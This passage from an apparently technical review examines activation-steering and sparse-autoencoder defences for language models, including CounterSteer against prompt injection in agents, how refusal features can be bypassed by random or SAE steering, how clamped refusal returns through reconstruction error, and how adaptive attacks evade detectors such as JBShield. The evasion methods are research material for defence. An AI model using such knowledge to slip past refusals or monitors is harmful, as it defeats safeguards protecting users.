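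The direction then had to pass a causal test on new episodes. Subtracting it had to make the model follow fewer injections and adding it had to make the model follow more, in both cases without stopping the agent from working. Four of the five models passed both parts. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, already followed every injection in the test, so adding the direction couldn't increase the rate. The test was worth running because Russinovich had steered with a direction that separated attacks cleanly, and attack success was still about 30%.

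With d as the direction at length one, σ as the usual spread of readings along it, and α as the strength, the edit is

u = h − ασd

h′ = ‖h‖ u / ‖u‖

The second step restores the activation's original length. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and ασ is 3, then u is (0, 4) and h′ is (0, 5).

The next table gives the results on 180 AgentDojo cases. Task completion is measured without attacks, as a percentage of what the unedited agent completed:

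| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

These are good results for a constant edit. It probably has fewer side effects than constant refusal steering because it applies only to the tool output, and it leaves answers to prompts without tool output unchanged. Under attack, the steered gpt-oss-20b completed more of its users' tasks than the unedited model did (73.9% of the normal level, against 62.5%). Llama's perfect score means little because the unedited model could complete only about a quarter of the tasks. The corresponding score for gpt-oss-20b ignores differences in the style of spaces and dashes, and it falls to 85.2% when those differences count.

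The edit does more damage when the agent has to reason about the text it affects. Russinovich put standard test questions inside tool outputs and found that gpt-oss-20b's maths score didn't change, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points and its instruction-following score by 15.2. The drop in instruction following makes sense, because the edit is designed to stop the model from treating text as instructions. Edits of the same size along two random directions reduced task completion even more, so disturbing the activations in any direction seems to cause much of the damage.

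Other defences offered different trade-offs in the same trial. On gpt-oss-20b, PIGuard, a text filter, let only 1.1% of attacks succeed but cut task completion to 58%. AGRI let 6.2% succeed with completion at 78%, and CounterSteer let 9.1% succeed with completion at 91%. On Qwen3 30B, AGRI preserved all of the agent's normal performance but let 10.0% of attacks succeed, compared with 7.2% for CounterSteer. Russinovich had to adapt AGRI for the trial, so its original developers might get better results.

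With CounterSteer, the only attacks that still worked on gpt-oss-20b were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. No attack succeeded in the other 141 cases, compared with 39% without the defence. When the user delegates authority in this way, the document's instructions become legitimate, so the signal that CounterSteer removes is weak or missing. The agent would need another way to know how far the user's permission extends.

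Tests with attackers that took the defence into account gave mostly encouraging results. An attacker that repeatedly revised its injections against the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3 30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence. An attacker with the exact steering vector succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes. Russinovich did not run such tests on Gemma or GLM.

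### Why bland injections get through

CounterSteer is much weaker against parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the tool call its user wanted but with a detail supplied by the attacker, such as a different account number. In a search over different wordings, at least one wording succeeded for 13 of 18 parameter manipulation attacks, but for only 3 of 18 attacks that tried to make the agent call a different tool. The most successful wordings were mild and presented the change as a routine correction.

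The direction came largely from injections that claimed authority, and it reduced the success of such attacks by 65% to 79%, but that of plain instructions by only 34%. Suppose an agent adopts outside text if either of two readings is above 2. The first measures claimed authority, and the second measures how well the text fits a detail the agent needs. An authoritative injection gives (4, 0) and a plain one gives (0, 4). Subtracting 3 from the authority reading gives (1, 0) and (−3, 4), so the agent ignores the authoritative injection but still adopts the plain one.

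In real models, the decision to adopt a bland correction may form only after the agent has read it. Probes on the injected text predicted attack success with an AUC of only 0.527, and probes near the end of the prompt did no better. Probes applied while the agent was writing the altered detail reached AUCs between 0.824 and 0.903. The agent typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning before using it. By then, the information was in the agent's own text, which CounterSteer does not edit.

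Russinovich tried steering there as well, using a direction found at the point where the agent writes the detail. At the highest steering strength that still let the agent work, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 without the extra steering. The signal at that point probably reflects a choice the agent has already made in its reasoning.

SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, was the only defence in the trial that resisted the search over wordings. It let 1 of the 18 attacks through, though its training data included similar wordings. For agents that handle payments or other sensitive details, Russinovich recommends adding a check outside the model that accepts a value only if it can be traced to the user or to a source the user named.

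## Tests of whether an edit is specific, complete and robust

Russinovich tested CounterSteer's directions by both subtracting and adding them. Many other trials skipped at least one of these checks, and even the two together don't show that an edit is safe to rely on. That takes answers to six questions:

| Question | Experiment | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing the feature change the behaviour? | Ablate it on prompts that normally produce the behaviour | Whether other features matter too |
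| Does adding it change the behaviour? | Add it on prompts where the behaviour is absent | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Does a random feature of equal size do the same? | Repeat the edit with many random directions | Whether other meaningful features would work as well |
| What else changes? | Test harmless prompts, ordinary tasks and other safety behaviour | Anything left untested |
| Can the behaviour return while the feature stays fixed? | Hold the feature in place and look for other internal changes that restore the behaviour | Whether a prompt could cause those changes |
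| Does the edit hold against an attacker who knows of it? | Design attacks against the defended model | What a stronger attacker could do |

### Removing and adding a feature

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows how specific an ablation can be. Gemma 2 9B refused every harmful request and every self-reference prompt in the test. Ablating 250 SAE features tied to refusals of harmful requests cut those refusals to 55% and left refusals of self-reference prompts at 100%. Ablating a different 250 cut refusals of self-reference prompts to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Ablating random features had no effect.

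The drop to 35% is partly due to the scoring, which matched stock phrases. When a judge model scored the responses, formal refusals of the self-reference prompts fell only from 65% to 40%, while evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%. So that edit mostly changed how the model declined, much as Kazei's "As" feature did.

The hydra effect can also hide the importance of an ablated component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the attention heads that normally supply the name lowered the model's preference for the right answer only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of known backup heads roughly tripled. When the researchers blocked the backup response, this compensation disappeared. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026)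 points out that setting a component to zero can move it far outside its normal range, so the model may be reacting to an abnormal activation rather than to the loss of information.

Adding a feature has a different weakness, because the result depends on where the activation starts. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied prompts whose wording had weakened refusal. Adding enough of a refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, compared with 1 of 13 for a random direction of equal size. But an amount that worked on one version of the prompts had no effect on another version, whose activations started lower along the refusal direction. A failed addition may therefore only mean that too little was added.

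Measuring a feature's activity cannot replace either experiment. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, predicted whether ablating a single SAE feature would raise or lower a model's output score. Predictions from gradients were right in 91% to 97% of the cases where ablation had any effect, while those from a linear probe were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends that developers validate a feature separately for monitoring and for steering, because five features easily passed one test but scored zero on the other. It also recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, since the new features may behave differently.

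### Random directions can break refusal

Random controls matter especially for refusal, because it is fragile. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models along random directions as they responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The models answered none of the requests without steering, but gave harmful answers 1% to 13% of the time with it, depending on the model and the request. The judge counted nonsense as safe, so broken output doesn't explain the increase.

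The pushes in the main test were large, at 50% to 75% of the average activation length, yet Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell by less than one point. A developer who checked only general ability would therefore have missed the damage to refusal.

Steering with SAE features was about as harmful as steering in random directions. Across all 100 requests, both produced harmful answers from Llama roughly 5% of the time. On a single request, SAE features produced harmful answers more often than random directions, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Some of the most harmful features had innocent labels, such as "brand identity", and were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a developer couldn't have identified them by reading their labels or comparing them with that direction.

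Of the 1,000 SAE features tested, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request. This count overstates the danger, because even a feature with a 5% success rate would be expected to produce harmful answers to about five requests out of 100. The most harmful feature did so for 35. Features that worked on one category of harm often failed on others, so testing only a few harmful requests would not reliably find the dangerous features.

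These results make it more serious that Das and colleagues' experiment had no random control. The results are less of a problem for edits that restore refusal, because random directions mostly failed to restore it in the tests that included them, such as Kwon's. However, random directions did stop some attacks in Ball and colleagues' experiments.

A random direction of equal length controls only for the size of the edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues with two further controls. One shuffled the labels on the training examples, which kept the data and the calculation but removed the contrast between the two behaviours. The other used random directions matched to the real vectors by how much they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts. This is the most demanding of the three controls, because two vectors of equal length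 can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero.

The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. If the real direction beats all n random ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions. Russinovich used only a few. In that test, CounterSteer's direction cut attack success to 2.6%, while a random direction left it at 19.1%, but the p-value was 0.125. The large difference is encouraging, but more random directions would have made the result much more convincing.

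A large edit can also have an effect because of its size rather than its direction. Kazei's three random directions had little effect at moderate strength, but one of them disrupted about half of the refusals tested when the change was larger than the activation. A control run at one strength therefore can't validate an edit made at a higher strength.

SAE features can also be compared with a baseline SAE that has random parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, although its features may still be useful for steering.

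### Side effects, and whether they can be predicted

An edit meant to make a model more useful can also make it less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to build two steering vectors, one to reduce refusals of harmless requests and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, for example, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%. But the steered models gave more harmful answers to direct requests, and existing jailbreaks worked better on them, succeeding more than 80% of the time and in some cases close to 99%.

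The first vector is a refusal vector in reverse, so its effect on harmful requests is expected. The JSON vector is more worrying because a data format has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to the first few words of the reply, since a model pushed towards a structured or agreeable opening is less likely to begin with a refusal. Anyone who steers a deployed model for any purpose should therefore retest its refusals.

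Testing every candidate feature this way is expensive. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap measurements could identify the messy features in advance. Duan took 300 SAE features from each of four models and measured two things while steering with them. The first is consistency, or whether the feature changes the scores of possible next tokens in the same way in different contexts. If Δᵢ is the change in context i and Δ̄ is the average change, then

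consistency = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

The second is spread, which is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably divided by the size of the effect on the token scores.

There is a simple reason to expect some of this to be predictable. If a later feature is sensitive to the direction g, steering by αd changes it by about α(g·d). A direction d that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb many later features, and the overlap can be calculated without steering. Duan combined measures of overlap with others, such as which features tend to be active together and how directly a feature affects the output. A regression on these measures ranked features it had not seen, and Duan then steered with the best- and worst-ranked ones on new text:

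| Model | Consistency: best-ranked | Worst-ranked | Spread: best-ranked | Worst-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The ranking clearly improved both measures in GPT-2, only consistency in Pythia, and only spread in Gemma and Llama. Spread fell by about a quarter in Llama, which is a worthwhile gain, but only by a tiny amount in Gemma. The most useful single measure also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the method for each one.

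Even the best-ranked features in Llama had a consistency of only 0.22, so the same push often had quite different effects in different contexts. The method might help a developer shorten a list of candidates, but it can't replace tests of the finished edit. Duan steered one token at a time on Wikipedia text and did not measure refusal, so a feature with little spread could still be one of those that make a model answer harmful requests.

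### When the suppressed behaviour returns

An edit can pass all these tests and still leave the model able to produce the behaviour in another way. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested this on a Gemma 2B model by clamping refusal features at a high value, as O'Brien and colleagues had done with Phi-3 Mini. They kept only the prompts that the model answered without the clamp and refused with it, because only those had a suppressed behaviour to restore. This left 24 of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

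They then left the clamp on and directly altered other parts of the model's activations, while the refusal features stayed close to their set values. The model stopped refusing in 23 of the 24 cases. On a second set of requests, from HarmBench, it stopped refusing in all 43 valid cases. Similar changes also restored 90 of 91 correct biology answers that a different clamp had suppressed.

The 95.8% figure measures how often the edit's visible effect, a refusal, disappeared. The original harmful answers returned less often. Only 15 of the 24 AdvBench replies and 19 of the 43 HarmBench replies were close to what the model had originally written. An automatic check classed four of the AdvBench replies as partial refusals and one as a full refusal or broken text.

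Clamping more features did not solve the problem. With 20 features clamped, the refusal still disappeared in 42 of 45 cases. With 61 features clamped, it disappeared in all 64 cases, but only eight replies resembled the original answers, probably because clamping so many features had damaged the model's output.

To see which part of each successful change caused the recovery, the team split the change into parts and applied them separately. The part in the SAE's reconstruction error ended the refusal by itself in 23 of 24 cases. The part in the other SAE features did so in two, and the part in the clamped features in none. This is the risk in the earlier two-number example, where part of the harm signal was in the error.

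However, the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the error to produce harmful answers. An SAE learns to reproduce the activations that ordinary text causes, and an artificial change doesn't have to resemble those, so much of it will probably fall in the error whatever its effect. The experiment also didn't test whether the same freedom to alter activations could make the model do something it had never been inclined to do. If it could, the recovery would partly reflect the power of direct changes to activations, not just a gap in this clamp. The changes were small, though, at about 5% of the size of the activations in the HarmBench test.

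Cui and colleagues describe the clamped features as causal handles but not complete bottlenecks. A handle influences the behaviour, while a bottleneck is a feature that, once clamped, leaves no other way for the behaviour to occur. Suppose a model refuses when a − b is greater than 1, where a is a refusal feature and b is a tendency to answer that the SAE misses. A request that gives a = 0 and b = 0 gets an answer. Clamping a at 3 raises the difference to 3 and the model refuses, so a is a handle. But if something then raises b to 2.5, the difference falls to 0.5 and the model answers, even though a is still 3. The feature would be a bottleneck only if refusal depended on a alone.

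*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction for interpretability in general, and warns that researchers often find a way to control a behaviour and describe it as the mechanism behind it. The refusal studies have mostly found ways to control refusal. Llama 2 still refused requests under its default system prompt after ablation, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions. Both results suggest that refusal has no single bottleneck.

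The experiment does not show that a prompt could undo the clamp's effect. Cui and colleagues changed the model's activations directly, whereas a chat user can reach only activations that some text produces. Someone with full access to an open model could simply switch off the clamp, so they wouldn't need this method. The test is most useful as a warning that a developer can't treat the feature's value as proof that the model is safe if the behaviour can return while the feature stays fixed.

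### Held-out attacks and attackers who know the defence

Testing on held-out attacks shows whether an edit works beyond the examples used to fit it, and it catches mistakes. In Russinovich's work, a rival version of CounterSteer won every comparison during development and then lost on the held-out test. The test is limited because people wrote the held-out attacks without the defence in mind. It measures how often the defence fails on a fixed sample, while an attacker needs only one failure and can keep looking for it.

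If a defence fails on 1% of the possible wordings of an attack, a held-out test would give an attack success rate of about 1%. But an attacker who tries 100 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who tries 300 has a 95% chance. CounterSteer's results follow this pattern. When attackers tried to make the agent call a different tool, only 0.7% of attempts worked, but 3 of 18 attacks (17%) succeeded with at least one of 24 wordings. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of working, about 15% of attacks would succeed at least once in 24 attempts.

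Real attackers can use each reply to decide what to try next. CounterSteer stopped all 2,052 attacks replayed on gpt-oss-20b from a public prompt-injection contest, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded 17.5% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair because most of the replayed attacks were out of date, and only 6% worked even without the defence. That is also a reason not to rely on replayed attacks.

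In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

The detector JBShield shows how this applies to defences that read activations. It flags a prompt only if two internal signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, are both high. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for optimised suffixes on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested it with attacks that took the detector into account, and on average 46.2% succeeded across five configurations. That average excludes requests for which the search produced no candidate attack, and counting them as failures lowers it to about 43%. The full version of JBShield,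 which also steers the model after detecting an attack, did better but still let through up to 30.7% of attacks.

Derya and Sunar then built a detector that is harder to evade. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It flags any prompt whose numbers resemble neither those of ordinary harmless requests nor those of ordinary harmful ones. To evade it, an attack has to weaken refusal while keeping all 15 numbers normal, and these aims conflict. The best attack designed with full knowledge of this detector succeeded 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

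On standard attacks, which ignore both defences, the comparison is much less favourable to the new detector. It caught more than JBShield on some attacks, but fewer on three important ones:

| Attack | JBShield | Multi-layer detector |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompt) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 77% | 58% |

A researcher with only these three rows would have chosen JBShield, which failed badly once attackers adapted to it. JBShield also had an advantage here, because it had been given examples of each type of attack and the new detector had been given none. The new detector missed 42% of PAIR prompts that nobody had adapted to it, so its 7% is not a general failure rate. An attacker might do better by rewriting requests than by optimising suffixes.

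The gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks varies a good deal. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several prompt-injection defences on Qwen3 4B. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of that difference arises because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had picked for being vulnerable. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that knowing about the defence hardly helped attackers. Attacks hidden in images succeeded 79% of the time on an undefended vision-language model, 12% with the defence in place, and at most 14% when the attacker knew about it.

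A low figure from a defence-aware test can mean that the defence is strong or that the search was weak. In the image test, each attack used a single altered patch for all 100 examples, and tailoring the patch to each example might have worked better. In the test of the multi-layer detector, the team that built the defence also designed the attacks, and the average search used 514 of its 600 allowed steps. Many searches must have run out of steps, so an attacker with more computing time could well exceed 7%.
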